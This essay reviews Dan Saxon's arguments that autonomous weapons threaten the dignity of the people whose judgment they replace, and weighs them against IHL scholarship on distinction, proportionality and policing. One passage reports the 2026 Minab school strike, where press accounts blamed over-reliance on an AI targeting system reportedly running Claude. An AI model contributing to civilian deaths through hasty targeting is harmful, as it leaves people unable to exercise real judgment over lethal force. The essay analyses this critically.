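# Dan Saxon on autonomous weapons, human dignity and human judgment in war

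## Dan Saxon's career and the law on new weapons

Dan Saxon is an international lawyer and former war crimes prosecutor who writes about autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets with no person directing them. He argues that some decisions in war oblige people to weigh one value against another, and that handing those decisions to fast machines harms the dignity of the people who should make them. He proposes that designers build weapons that work with people, at a pace that leaves time for human judgment. He makes this case in his Leiden dissertation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), and in a book, *Fighting Machines* (2021).

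According to his Leiden University staff profile, Saxon has investigated and prosecuted serious international crimes for nearly 30 years. His book *To Save Her Life* (2007) deals with disappearance in Guatemala and the role the United States played there. From 1998 to 2010 he was a prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars, and he held a senior post for the last four of those years. In 2011 and 2012 he was legal adviser to the UN inquiry on Syria. This work fits the view he states in his dissertation that "all law is based on the allocation of responsibility."

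Saxon became interested in weapons at Cambridge, where he was a visiting professor in 2010–11. In the preface to his dissertation, he traces this interest to an article by the lawyer Jack Beard, "Law and War in the Virtual Era" (2009), which prompted him to start work on an edited volume about new military technology. He moved to Leiden University College in The Hague in 2013 and received his doctorate from Leiden in 2016. From 2017 to 2022 he was senior legal adviser to the prosecutor's office of the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, another war crimes court in The Hague. He then returned to Leiden, where he is now a senior lecturer.

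### Autonomous and automatic weapons

In the dissertation, Saxon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. He took the definition almost unchanged from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, and it includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. Saxon notes that British doctrine at the time was much stricter, requiring the machine to understand its commanders' broader intent and be as aware of its situation as a human would be. Armed forces have arguably had autonomous weapons for decades under the American definition, but probably had none under the British one.

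An automatic system runs a program that its makers fixed in advance and does the same thing each time, while an autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that a person has set. Saxon's main concern is how much freedom of manoeuvre people give a system, which varies widely across his examples.

Many navies mount the Phalanx on their ships as a last defence against incoming aircraft and missiles. According to the US Navy, it can on its own search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on a threat, then check whether the shot worked. Its job is narrow, and it operates without a person only because the threats move so fast. Saxon cites a count of at least thirty countries that have defensive systems of this general kind.

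The Harpy, made in Israel, has much more autonomy. It is a loitering munition, a missile that patrols a large area from the air until it detects an enemy air-defence radar, which it then destroys. The last human decision seems to be the decision to launch. But when Saxon asked the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, a spokesperson replied in June 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when the system acquires targets, and that no current system has the loitering mode. The company's publicity described a weapon that "operates autonomously" and loiters for many hours, attacking radars as they emit. The two accounts seem incompatible unless the man in the loop is whoever launches the missile. Saxon took the publicity as a sign that the technology had existed for years.

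The breadth of the definition affects the legal argument. A few years before the dissertation, the law professor Markus Wagner (2012) held in *Autonomy in the Battlespace* that no military had yet used an autonomous weapon in combat. He classed sentry guns and similar devices as automated, and reserved "autonomous" for machines that find and engage targets without being programmed to hit a specific object. A critic who counts the Phalanx as autonomous will struggle to show that all such weapons are unlawful, since few people object to shooting down a missile. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons, argues that critics define them far too broadly.

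### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not fighting. The main treaty text for the three rules that matter most here is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Gunners may shell an ammunition depot; they may not shell a vegetable market.
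- **Proportionality** bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sniper would break it.
- **Precautions in attack** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. A commander who can bomb a factory at night, after the workers have gone home, should not do it at noon.

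The rules are hard to apply mechanically. A civilian object, such as a road bridge, can become a lawful target when the enemy uses it to move military supplies, and can regain its protection when that use stops. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so the number of civilians killed does not by itself determine whether an attack was lawful. No one has found a formula for deciding when expected civilian harm is "excessive". In 2000, a committee that studied NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, where Saxon then worked, acknowledged that it is not easy to weigh innocent lives against the capture of a military objective.

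Article 36 of the same Protocol also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine, before using it in battle, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

### The 2013 volume

The project that began at Cambridge became *International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War* (2013), which Saxon edited. In it, scholars and military officers analysed new technologies and recommended ways for armed forces to use them lawfully, including changes to military doctrine. Michael Schmitt, a prominent scholar of the laws of war who has since argued against a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote the foreword.

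The thirteen chapters of *International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War* cover much more than robots. David Turns asks what counts as an "attack" in cyber war, and Heather Harrison Dinniss asks who counts as a participant when the fighters are hackers. Neil Davison writes about weapons that their makers call "non-lethal". Charles Garraway examines superior responsibility, a commander's liability for the crimes of subordinates, at a time when commanders have almost unlimited information. Alexander Bolt, a lieutenant-colonel, discusses the legal adviser's role in the use of autonomous weapons.

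Saxon gave the part on autonomous systems a heading about ensuring that they comply with the law. Not all his contributors thought they could.

William Boothby, the author of an earlier book on weapons law, came closest to saying yes. In Saxon's summary, Boothby concludes that using autonomous weapons will be lawful in at least some situations, depending on what the technology can do. That is a limited permission, and Boothby's other writing is also cautious. Wagner cites Boothby's earlier book to support the view that fully autonomous weapons are suitable only for remote targets with few civilians nearby. In a later work, which Opinio Juris' *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace* (2019) reviews, Boothby wrote that offensive autonomous weapons were, for the time being, unlikely to be able to distinguish military targets from civilians.

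According to Wagner, David Akerson's chapter "The Illegality of Offensive Lethal Autonomy" mainly argues that states outlawed blinding weapons because they found them repulsive, and that offensive autonomous weapons deserve the same kind of prohibition. States adopted the protocol against blinding lasers in 1995, and Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents it as a model for a ban on "killer robots". Because Akerson's argument is limited to offensive weapons, it presumably doesn't cover ship defences like the Phalanx.

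Unlike Boothby's answer, Akerson's does not change as sensors and software improve. That is its attraction, but the comparison with blinding lasers is weaker than it looks. A blinding laser inflicts a particular injury, and that injury is what repels people. An autonomous weapon may fire the same missile a pilot would have fired and leave the same wounds. People are repelled by how the decision was made, and a protocol about lasers is not much of a precedent for that. The argument also doesn't match the paper's title. States had to write a new treaty text to outlaw blinding lasers, so the parallel supports making offensive autonomy illegal more than it shows that it already is. Wagner lists Akerson among the writers who find the existing law inadequate.

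Wagner's own chapter falls between these two, but much closer to Akerson. It contrasts measuring with judging. Weapons could already match a target's shape and dimensions against a stored pattern, and Wagner expected them soon to do this accurately enough for certain kinds of target. Judging people is harder. Wagner imagines soldiers about to search a village house on a false tip. The villagers carry the kirpan, a dagger that Sikhs wear for religious reasons. Two boys run towards the gate after a ball, and their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers do not understand. A soldier would probably see a frightened parent, but a machine might register two armed targets approaching fast and an agitated third behind them.

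Proportionality is harder still. When a pilot or drone operator carries out an attack, somebody weighs civilian harm against military advantage at the time, but Wagner argues that a fully autonomous weapon would move much of that work back to the programming stage. Programmers would have to write rules for valuing a military gain, setting a tolerable level of civilian loss and comparing the two, in situations that nobody has seen yet. They would also have to decide whose values to use. Wagner retells the story of a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. The general reasoned that the civilians had seen armed insurgents coming and going and should have known that the compound was now a target. Wagner finds this debatable at the very least, and asks whose reading of the law should go into the code if a senior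 commander's is open to such doubt.

Wagner concludes that the law permits fully autonomous weapons only where the target is remote, civilians are very unlikely to be present, and commanders can be certain of both at the start of the mission. Few operations meet those conditions, so Wagner thinks the weapons would be useless.

Parts of this are less convincing now. Wagner, writing in 2012, limited the claim about what machines could not recognise to "at this time", and software that can tell a child chasing a ball from an attacker is no longer far-fetched. The general's story is as much evidence against trusting people with these decisions as against trusting programmers. The Protocol also does not require the weapon itself to do the weighing. Its article on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Boothby thinks planners can do some of the judging in advance.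 The point about proportionality remains more convincing, because no sensor can measure how many lives a bridge is worth.

Lawyers are still having much the same argument. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) renews the legal defence of autonomous weapons. It argues that critics misread the principle of distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately, and that they ignore how armed forces develop and deploy these weapons. The same year, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, the International Committee of the Red Cross stood by its recommendation that states adopt new binding rules.

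### From the volume to the book

Saxon next wrote about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive, in a 2014 article and a 2016 chapter of the same title. His dissertation came out in December 2016. In its preface he explains that the debate had grown since the edited volume and that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet written a monograph on it. In the dissertation he asks whether there are responsibilities of human reasoning that people should keep whatever the machine can do, whereas Boothby and Wagner mostly ask whether a machine can follow the rules. Saxon accepts in the preface that armed forces will in certain circumstances be able to use autonomous weapons consistently with international law.

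*Fighting Machines* grew out of the same work. Its publisher, the University of Pennsylvania Press, dates its release to 3 December 2021, although Leiden University and most citations give 2022. Saxon states his thesis in nearly the same sentence in both works. In the dissertation he objects to delegating "complex, value-based judgments" to autonomous weapons, whereas in the book, as quoted in Anna-Katharina Ferl's (2022) review, he objects to delegating "moral judgement". The dissertation's phrase better fits a commander's legal weighing of advantage against civilian harm, while the book's phrase fits its account of dignity, which Ferl describes as drawing on Kant and resting on moral agency.

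The supporting claims also changed. The dissertation has four propositions, including that autonomous weapons will undermine the function of law, by which Saxon means its use in adjusting rights between people and between people and states. The publisher's summary of *Fighting Machines* has three propositions and omits this one. It is also more specific about whose dignity is at stake, naming soldiers, commanders and law enforcement officers. After the book, Saxon returned to a prosecutor's question in a 2024 chapter on military AI and the accountability of individuals and states for war crimes in Ukraine.

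## Human dignity and the speed of machine decisions

Most people who say that autonomous weapons offend human dignity mean the dignity of the person killed. They include Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force on its own. In a later talk, which Saxon takes as his main target, Asaro defended this duty by arguing that people deserve respect, including a valid reason, before anyone takes away their rights. The reason matters most when the right at stake is life, because death is irrevocable. In his view, a program only calculates, so it cannot give the victim the human review they deserve. Asaro also called algorithms "locked in" because, unlike people, machines cannot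 develop new moral values.

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, raised the issue at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, when he was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. Stop Killer Robots' *In memoriam Christof Heyns* (2021) quotes his view that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life. Heyns believed that a dignified death, even in war, requires some human thought in the decision to kill. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he held that the rights to life and dignity would forbid full autonomy even if the weapons targeted better than people do and could save many lives. Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points".

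### What an attacker owes the victim

In his dissertation, Saxon agrees with Asaro and Heyns that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity, but he thinks the dignity at stake is that of the soldiers and commanders whose judgment the weapons replace, rather than that of the people killed.

Saxon points out that soldiers have never owed their victims a reason. The laws of war let a combatant kill an enemy combatant without explanation, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack will probably never learn how the attacker weighed their lives. If military necessity is pressing enough, an army retreating through its own country may even destroy things that civilians need to survive, such as by flooding low-lying land. Saxon finds nothing in the treaty commentary to suggest that the army must explain itself. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the victim must receive a reason, but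 it is weaker against the view that somebody must have had one, which seems closer to what troubles Asaro. Later in the chapter, Saxon himself worries that fast weapons will bring about a "de facto absence of 'reasons' for lethal force".

Saxon also relies on the courts, which treat killing and degradation as separate wrongs. In *Kvočka* (2001), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, because causing death differs from humiliating someone. The European Court of Human Rights likewise examines the right to life separately from the ban on degrading treatment. In a 2007 case against Turkey, it found that a father had suffered degrading treatment when he was shown his son's mutilated body, but it did not find that the dead son had. Saxon concludes that degradation depends on how people are treated and why, regardless of who or what treats them.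 A weapon would degrade its targets only if its makers gave it some wish to humiliate, and armies have little incentive to ask for that.

The case law probably can't support so strong a conclusion. The judges were classifying offences, and a court can treat murder and humiliation as separate crimes without deciding whether some ways of killing insult the victim. Saxon also cites no judgment holding that a commander suffers an indignity when a computer picks the target, so if the lack of a precedent counts against Asaro, it counts against Saxon's alternative too.

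Saxon cites a contrary ruling in a footnote. In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court called human life the vital basis of human dignity, and Saxon accepts that in Germany a state that violates the right to life also offends against dignity. The court objected that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save other people, which sounds much like the complaint about data points. But the passengers' dignity was at stake even though a government minister would have given the order, so the ruling doesn't support the view that the machine is what makes the killing undignified.

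Saxon has some sympathy for Asaro's point about moral growth. At Fredericksburg in 1862, Confederate troops beat back a Union attack but chose not to pursue the weakened army. One of their officers later said they had no appetite for more bloodshed. But plenty of people never grow morally, and Saxon gives many examples, including a British soldier's account of killing Germans on the Somme as they came out of their trenches with their hands up. He also quotes Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who said in 2011 that a robot could be programmed to behave more ethically on the battlefield than a human being. The reply works, but it weakens Saxon's own position, because the more he says about human cruelty, the harder it is to see why human judgment in battle deserves protection.

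None of this has settled the question about the victim. Haiden (2025) still begins *Non-conscious on conscious violence* by asking why a machine's decision to kill would violate anyone's dignity.

### The dignity of the person who should decide

Saxon was not the first to think of the people on the other side of the weapon. As Saxon acknowledges in a footnote, Heyns told a UN meeting of experts in 2015 that removing the decision to kill from military officers violates their dignity as well. Saxon turned this secondary point into the centre of his case. In outline, the dissertation's argument runs as follows:

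1. International law rests on respect for human dignity.
2. Dignity includes personal autonomy, which covers reasoning about grave choices and answering for them.
3. As weapons become faster, people lose the time they need for that reasoning.
4. Delegating grave choices to fast weapons therefore harms the dignity of the people who should make them, and breaches international law.

In the dissertation's third chapter, Saxon defines dignity as having two components, personal autonomy and respect for a person's human rights. He takes the human rights component largely from Asaro and the philosopher Michael Rosen. The autonomy component moves the argument from the victim to the operator. When judges write about autonomy, they usually mean the freedom to run one's own life, as in cases about marriage or medical treatment, but Saxon also includes responsibility. He argues that people gain dignity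 by carrying responsibilities and have an obligation to keep them. He compares this to the duty to vote in countries such as Australia, and observes that history is full of campaigns to win responsibilities, such as women's suffrage, rather than to give them up.

On this account, a soldier who gladly leaves the killing to a machine loses dignity by doing so. Saxon accepts this, though he grants that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers terrible memories. He argues that dignity is more than the absence of suffering, and he is prepared to defend limits on delegation even if they amount to "principled paternalism". But people usually regard choosing to delegate as a use of their autonomy. Saxon cites Dan Zupan, a writer on military ethics, who thinks soldiers who suspend their private judgment in battle may be showing "moral humility", which affirms their dignity. If that is true of a soldier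 who defers to a commander, Saxon needs to explain why it could never be true of one who defers to a reliable machine.

The book seems to differ from the dissertation on what machines can do. According to Anna-Katharina Ferl's review of *Fighting Machines*, Saxon holds that machines will never be able to think and communicate about difficult concepts and values. In the dissertation, he allows that artificial intelligence may one day equal or surpass human reasoning, but says that the loss to the operator would remain. The dissertation's argument is safer because progress in AI can't refute it.

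### Why speed matters more than autonomy

In the dissertation's opening chapter, Saxon says the greatest challenge to human dignity comes from the speed of these weapons, "and not their autonomy per se". A person can watch a slow autonomous weapon, notice it is about to make a mistake, and stop it. If the weapon acts within milliseconds, the mistake is over before anyone notices it. People can read the electronic records afterwards, but Saxon thinks the records will convey little of the thinking behind the machine's instructions.

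Saxon also expects officers who leave hard decisions to machines to get gradually worse at making them, because people develop judgment by making such decisions and reflecting on them. These officers will then be less able to step in when something unexpected requires a human decision.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two defenders of autonomous weapons, reply that people are never really "out of the loop", since they choose when and where to deploy a weapon and what limits to build into it. Saxon answers that if a weapon acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, its operators are out of the loop in practice. At best they become "programmers of the law", which he considers a poor substitute for applying the law themselves. The two sides disagree partly about when a decision takes place. Planners can make some of the judgments in advance, as Boothby holds, but that is much less likely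 to be enough for a weapon that will spend hours looking for targets nobody has seen yet.

Swarms make this worse. A swarm is a large group of robots that communicate and coordinate among themselves, using methods that grew out of attempts to model bird flocks and fish schools. Saxon's examples include thirteen autonomous boats that the US Navy tested together, and LOCUST, a set of cheap flying weapons that share information to find and attack targets. Navy officials said that a human would always monitor LOCUST and be able to take control. Saxon calls the technology a "tipping point" and doubts that such control will remain possible as swarms grow.

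In an invented example, one supervisor oversees 40 drones, and each drone proposes a target every 20 seconds. The supervisor receives two proposals a second and has half a second to review each. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, the swarm needs 60 supervisors, which is more people than drones. One supervisor could manage if each drone proposed a target only once every 20 minutes.

The supervisor in this example is overwhelmed because there are so many drones. None of them is especially fast, and a human spotter could easily report a target every 20 seconds. Saxon's concern is therefore better described as the number of decisions that reach each person in a given time than as speed. An army can raise that number by buying more machines or employing fewer people, without making any weapon faster.

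### Whether people use the time they have

Saxon's argument also assumes that people with enough time will exercise judgment, but some of the evidence in his dissertation suggests that they often don't. He cites research on people who supervise drones, some of whom must watch a house for hours in case someone comes out. They get bored and complacent, and may miss what they were waiting for or cause civilian deaths. He also cites research on the opposite problem, which found that watching several robots at once can be too much for one person.

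People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988, the US Navy ship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because the crew misread accurate data from the ship's combat system and believed the climbing plane was descending. Saxon uses the case to show that people and machines need the right division of work. It also shows that having a person in the loop can be little protection against such mistakes.

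The 2026 war in Iran is a much larger case, though a disputed one. The United States used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help with targeting. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many officers can work at once and may have prepared some strikes well in advance.

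One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

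If a person did approve each strike, Maven was not an autonomous weapon under the definition Saxon uses. That makes the case more relevant to his argument about speed, because it would mean that haste can prevent a person from exercising real judgment even when the law, the doctrine and the software all leave the decision to them. But nobody has shown publicly that haste caused the Minab strike, and an officer relying on old intelligence can approve a strike on the wrong building even after long deliberation.

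### From a guiding concept to a legal duty

Saxon's argument is weakest where he infers a breach of the law from a violation of dignity. He states in his formal propositions that when autonomous weapons undermine human reasoning, killing with them violates human dignity "and, therefore, international law".

Dignity matters to international law. The preamble to the UN Charter affirms "the dignity and worth of the human person", and dozens of treaties repeat the idea. Saxon cites research which found the term in the constitutions of nearly 85% of countries as of 2012. But he calls dignity a "guiding legal concept" and a starting point, not a precise rule of treaty or custom. He accepts that it is not absolute and that states can sometimes justify violating it. He also grants that states do not protect dignity consistently, so under the traditional test of customary law, no rule obliges them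 to respect it. He finds only a minimal duty for states to commit themselves in law to protecting dignity, which a state could meet with a line in its constitution while still buying swarms of autonomous weapons.

A guiding concept can still influence how lawyers read binding rules. For example, the duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify whether an attacker must slow a weapon down so that someone can check its targets. A court that took Saxon's view of dignity could decide that the attacker must. This is a reasonable use of the idea, but it depends on an existing rule and would not make fast weapons unlawful in general. Saxon comes close to conceding this when he writes that, in a strictly legal sense, "no harm is done" if high-speed algorithms reach the right decisions under the law.

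Critics also object that dignity is too vague. Sharkey (2018) examined its several meanings and concluded that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity in some ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Sharkey therefore advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* adds that supporters of a ban have not agreed on any feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always in conflict with dignity.

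Saxon avoids part of this problem because he doesn't claim that every autonomous weapon violates dignity. But his argument reaches well beyond autonomous weapons. Denny Traas, a Dutch air force colonel, told Saxon in an interview that F-16 pilots had to work out from several instruments whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, while the F-35 would combine the data and present an answer. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," Traas said, adding that at least he would not have to spend time on it. The F-35 has a pilot, but a fast machine makes a grave decision that the pilot used to make. Saxon needs to either accept that crewed fighter jets raise the same concern about dignity or explain what makes them different.

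Saxon criticises the phrase "meaningful human control" for being open to many readings, but concedes that it is "not unreasonable" to say the same of dignity. He defends dignity on the grounds that international law has rested on it for generations, whereas "meaningful human control" has no basis in that law, but this longer legal history doesn't make dignity any less vague.

### Lives against dignity

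Saxon admits that leaving decisions to people rather than autonomous weapons may sometimes lead to more deaths, but he still thinks that delegating them does too much long-term harm, except in extraordinary circumstances. He argues that dignity must sometimes outweigh even the right to life. Ferl quotes a line from the book, "we must choose between different dignities", and takes him to mean a choice between saving lives now and protecting people's lasting humanity and moral agency.

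Other writers also hold that better machines would not end the debate. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* calls these weapons a threat to human dignity, and Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against them even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. This kind of objection has an advantage over one about poor sensors, because better engineering can't answer it.

But Saxon's version has a difficulty that Heyns's lacks. Saxon quotes Heyns's words about dignity outweighing the right to life, but Heyns was concerned mainly with the dignity of the person in danger of being killed. Saxon applies the principle to the officer instead, so that a civilian may die to preserve the officer's chance to deliberate. It is hard to imagine the civilian agreeing to this. Saxon's own example of "conflicting dignities" makes the problem plainer. Abraham Lincoln refused to return freed slaves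 to their owners in exchange for Union prisoners, and thousands of prisoners went on suffering in Southern camps. Lincoln was protecting people from slavery, which matters much more than an operator's opportunity to reflect.

Saxon's best answer is that if a whole profession stops thinking about killing, more people may eventually die, including civilians. That could be true, but it is a prediction about future deaths, and someone who makes it is again arguing from the number of lives lost.

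In a review of *Fighting Machines*, Ferl objects to choosing between the dignity of the people who operate these weapons and the dignity of the people they target, because Ferl sees the two as inseparable. Flawed and biased data can wrong both the victim whom a system mistakenly selects and the operator who trusts it blindly. Ferl also thinks Saxon gives soldiers too much credit. The book draws on the Vietnam veteran Karl Marlantes, who has written thoughtfully about killing, but it does not account for those who committed atrocities in the same war. Ferl does praise the book's legal range, especially its treatment of human rights law. In an endorsement for the publisher, the legal philosopher David Luban calls *Fighting Machines* the best book he knows on the law and morality of autonomous weapons, and agrees that responsibility is central to a fighter's dignity.

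The objection about atrocities is serious, but a defender of Saxon could reply that he wants a person to be answerable for a killing, whether or not that person behaves well. People who commit war crimes had the capacity to refuse, which is why courts can convict them. This reply defends the idea of moral agency but does little for the people killed in those crimes.

Saxon must also explain why an autopilot does not harm a pilot's dignity, since it too takes over decisions on which lives depend. Saxon replies that autopilots and self-driving cars follow "mechanical" rules, such as altitudes and speed limits, which normally need little thought. A weapon may have to apply conflicting principles in a changing situation, and people die as a result. The distinction is sensible, but it separates kinds of decision rather than kinds of machine. A self-driving car that must either hit a cyclist or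 swerve into oncoming traffic can no longer rely on mechanical rules, while a missile that attacks enemy radars in an empty stretch of desert may never need more than such rules.

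## Decisions in battle and policing, and who answers for crimes

In the dissertation's fifth chapter, Saxon asks which steps of an attack require someone to weigh military necessity against humanity. He wants people to keep those steps, which he calls value-based decisions, and would give machines most of the others. He then extends the argument to human rights law and criminal law. His later book, *Fighting Machines*, has chapters on the same three bodies of law, but the details below come from the dissertation.

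Much of choosing a target involves no weighing of values. Saxon would let machines gather data, calculate expected damage, and combine information to identify people and objects as friendly or hostile. He would also let them handle close-quarters combat, where he thinks soldiers act mostly on instinct. He would have only people judge proportionality and make the final decisions about precautions.

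A checklist that US targeting staff used in 2012 shows roughly where a computer can help and where human judgment is needed. Staff had to ask whether they had positively identified the target, whether civilians or protected objects were within the weapon's reach, whether another weapon or method would reduce the harm, and how many civilians the attack would probably kill or injure. A computer can help answer all of these questions. Staff then had to judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether a higher level of command should decide.

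Saxon is too willing to leave some tasks to machines. Close-quarters combat often takes place in houses with civilians in the next room, and he says himself that launching a weapon that can't recognise a surrender would be unlawful. Someone who decides whether twelve deaths are excessive also relies on the machine to have found the right building and counted the residents correctly.

### Why proportionality resists calculation

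A programmer could try to write the proportionality rule as an instruction to call off the attack if *H* > *T*(*A*). Here *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the expected military advantage, and *T*(*A*) is the most harm that an advantage of that size can justify. Western armed forces already use software to estimate *H*.

*A* is much harder, because lawyers disagree about what counts as an advantage. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol counts only ground gained and damage to the enemy's forces, while the US law of war manual lets a commander consider the full strategic context. Lawyers also disagree about *T*. The commentary says civilian losses should never be extensive, which limits *T* however great the advantage. The *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare rejects that limit and says a large enough advantage can justify extensive harm.

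This doesn't prove that a machine could never make the judgment, since commanders have no formula either. Courts ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Software that learned from thousands of past decisions might come to agree with reasonable commanders without anyone writing down *T*, but it would reproduce the values of the commanders it learned from.

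If an air force sends a loitering missile to destroy an enemy air-defence radar in an empty desert, thirty kilometres from the nearest house, *H* is practically zero. Any real military advantage is then enough, whatever the value of *T*, and a planner can decide this before launch. Saxon accepts that attacks in deserts and on the high seas can be lawful for this reason, provided the weapon can recognise people who are trying to surrender.

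If the same radar were on the roof of an apartment building, a strike at night would probably kill twelve residents. Twelve deaths might not be excessive if the radar protects the headquarters of a major offensive, but they almost certainly would be excessive if its crew will abandon it in the morning. The attacker might also be able to jam the radar, or wait until the residents have gone to work. The radar gives off the same signal in each case, so the missile can't use the signal to determine whether the attack would be lawful. Under Saxon's division of work, the machine finds the radar and estimates the deaths, and a person decides whether to attack.

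### Judging in advance

The weapons lawyer William Boothby thinks a person can sometimes make this decision before launch. The planner specifies the area to search, the target, the munitions, and how closely an object must match the target before the weapon fires. In the radar example, the planner could exclude the city from the search area.

Saxon replies that war is too unpredictable for this. Planning only brings the weapon "to the entrance of the battlespace", and nobody can program it for everything that may happen afterwards. If the radar is on a truck, it may be in the desert when the planner approves the mission and beside a village market when the missile detects it.

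Saxon agrees with Boothby that planning may be enough for a whole mission in a thinly populated or purely military area. They differ over how much can safely change between the last human decision and the explosion, which depends on the size of the search area, the length of the mission and how easily the targets can move. Armed forces have long accepted some delay. Saxon recounts that President Clinton was aghast to learn that the cruise missiles he had sent against Iraq's intelligence headquarters carried no cameras and could not be turned back. However, someone had already chosen the building those missiles were flying to.

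War on the Rocks, a defence website, also places human judgment in the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. It adds that the US military is preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This is a serious problem for Saxon, because a person who can't contact a weapon can't approve its targets. An army in that position has to rely on judgment made in advance or not use the weapon.

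### Whether faster weapons would shorten wars

Saxon also considers the objection that fast weapons could save lives. A swarm that overwhelms the enemy might end a war sooner and with fewer deaths. Limits on swarms would then prolong the suffering that the laws of war exist to reduce. The idea dates back at least to the American Civil War, when the code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army declared that "sharp wars are brief".

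Saxon replies that armies can have much of the benefit without the loss by giving machines dangerous work and leaving complex decisions to people. He adds that commanders need experience to recognise when a fast weapon would save lives, and won't gain it if such weapons become the default.

His first reply works only if an army that pauses for human decisions can still win. Saxon admits that weapons may one day be so fast that deliberate assessment becomes "impossible and/or suicidal". But the objection is also speculative, because it assumes that only one side has the swarm. Two armies with equally good swarms might kill more people without either surrendering sooner.

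### What better machines would change

Saxon argues on grounds of both competence and dignity that humans should make proportionality judgments. On competence, he argued in 2016 that "given the present state of artificial intelligence", it would be illegal to deploy a lethal autonomous weapon without humans working with it in situations that required such judgments. He relied on a 2014 article by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, for the limits of machine vision, but noted that another scholar, Peter Margulies, already thought machine recognition had greatly improved. This evidence is now at least ten years old, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

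Saxon thought a future weapon with no fear or fatigue might wait longer than soldiers before firing, tell civilians from combatants more accurately, and sometimes assess proportionality better. He criticised Human Rights Watch for claiming, without scientific evidence, that no program could duplicate the human judgment involved. He also rejected its complaint that machines lack compassion, because the laws of war don't require compassion.

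The dignity claim would still apply after all these improvements, because it concerns what people lose by handing the decision over. Shany's objection would too, because it rests on the importance of a human capacity to act.

But the two claims have very different legal force. An army that leaves proportionality judgments to an incompetent machine breaks a binding rule. If the machine is competent, the army at most violates dignity, which Saxon calls a guiding concept. His legal case therefore weakens as the technology improves, even if his moral case does not. He concludes the chapter by saying that armed forces "should not field fully autonomous weapons", which goes further than his desert example supports.

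### Policing and counter-terrorism

In war, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter for belonging to the enemy's forces, but police officers generally have to consider what the person in front of them is doing. In the dissertation's sixth chapter, Saxon takes the rule for police mainly from the European Convention on Human Rights. State agents may use lethal force only as a last resort, when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. Police may not shoot a burglar who endangers nobody, even if he will otherwise get away.

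The rule also covers planning. *McCann* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar, fearing they were about to set off a car bomb. A majority of the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because it could have planned and carried out the operation without killing them.

Saxon thought the machines of 2016 could not apply such a test, so using them to kill in police operations would be unlawful. But he concedes that better machines might kill less often than police officers do. An officer may shoot a suspect who is about to shoot her. If the suspect is facing a robot, there is no officer to protect, and lethal force is unnecessary unless someone else is in immediate danger. Saxon even says that human rights law "should require" the use of such a weapon where it can feasibly reduce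 the need for lethal force.

Saxon tries to limit this concession by arguing that police must escalate force gradually, so they have little use for a weapon whose main advantage is speed. But the robot in his example saves lives because it is expendable, and it would do so even if it were slow. A better answer is that a remote-controlled robot is just as expendable and lets an officer decide whether to fire. The concession is therefore a good reason to send robots into danger, but not to let them decide whom to shoot.

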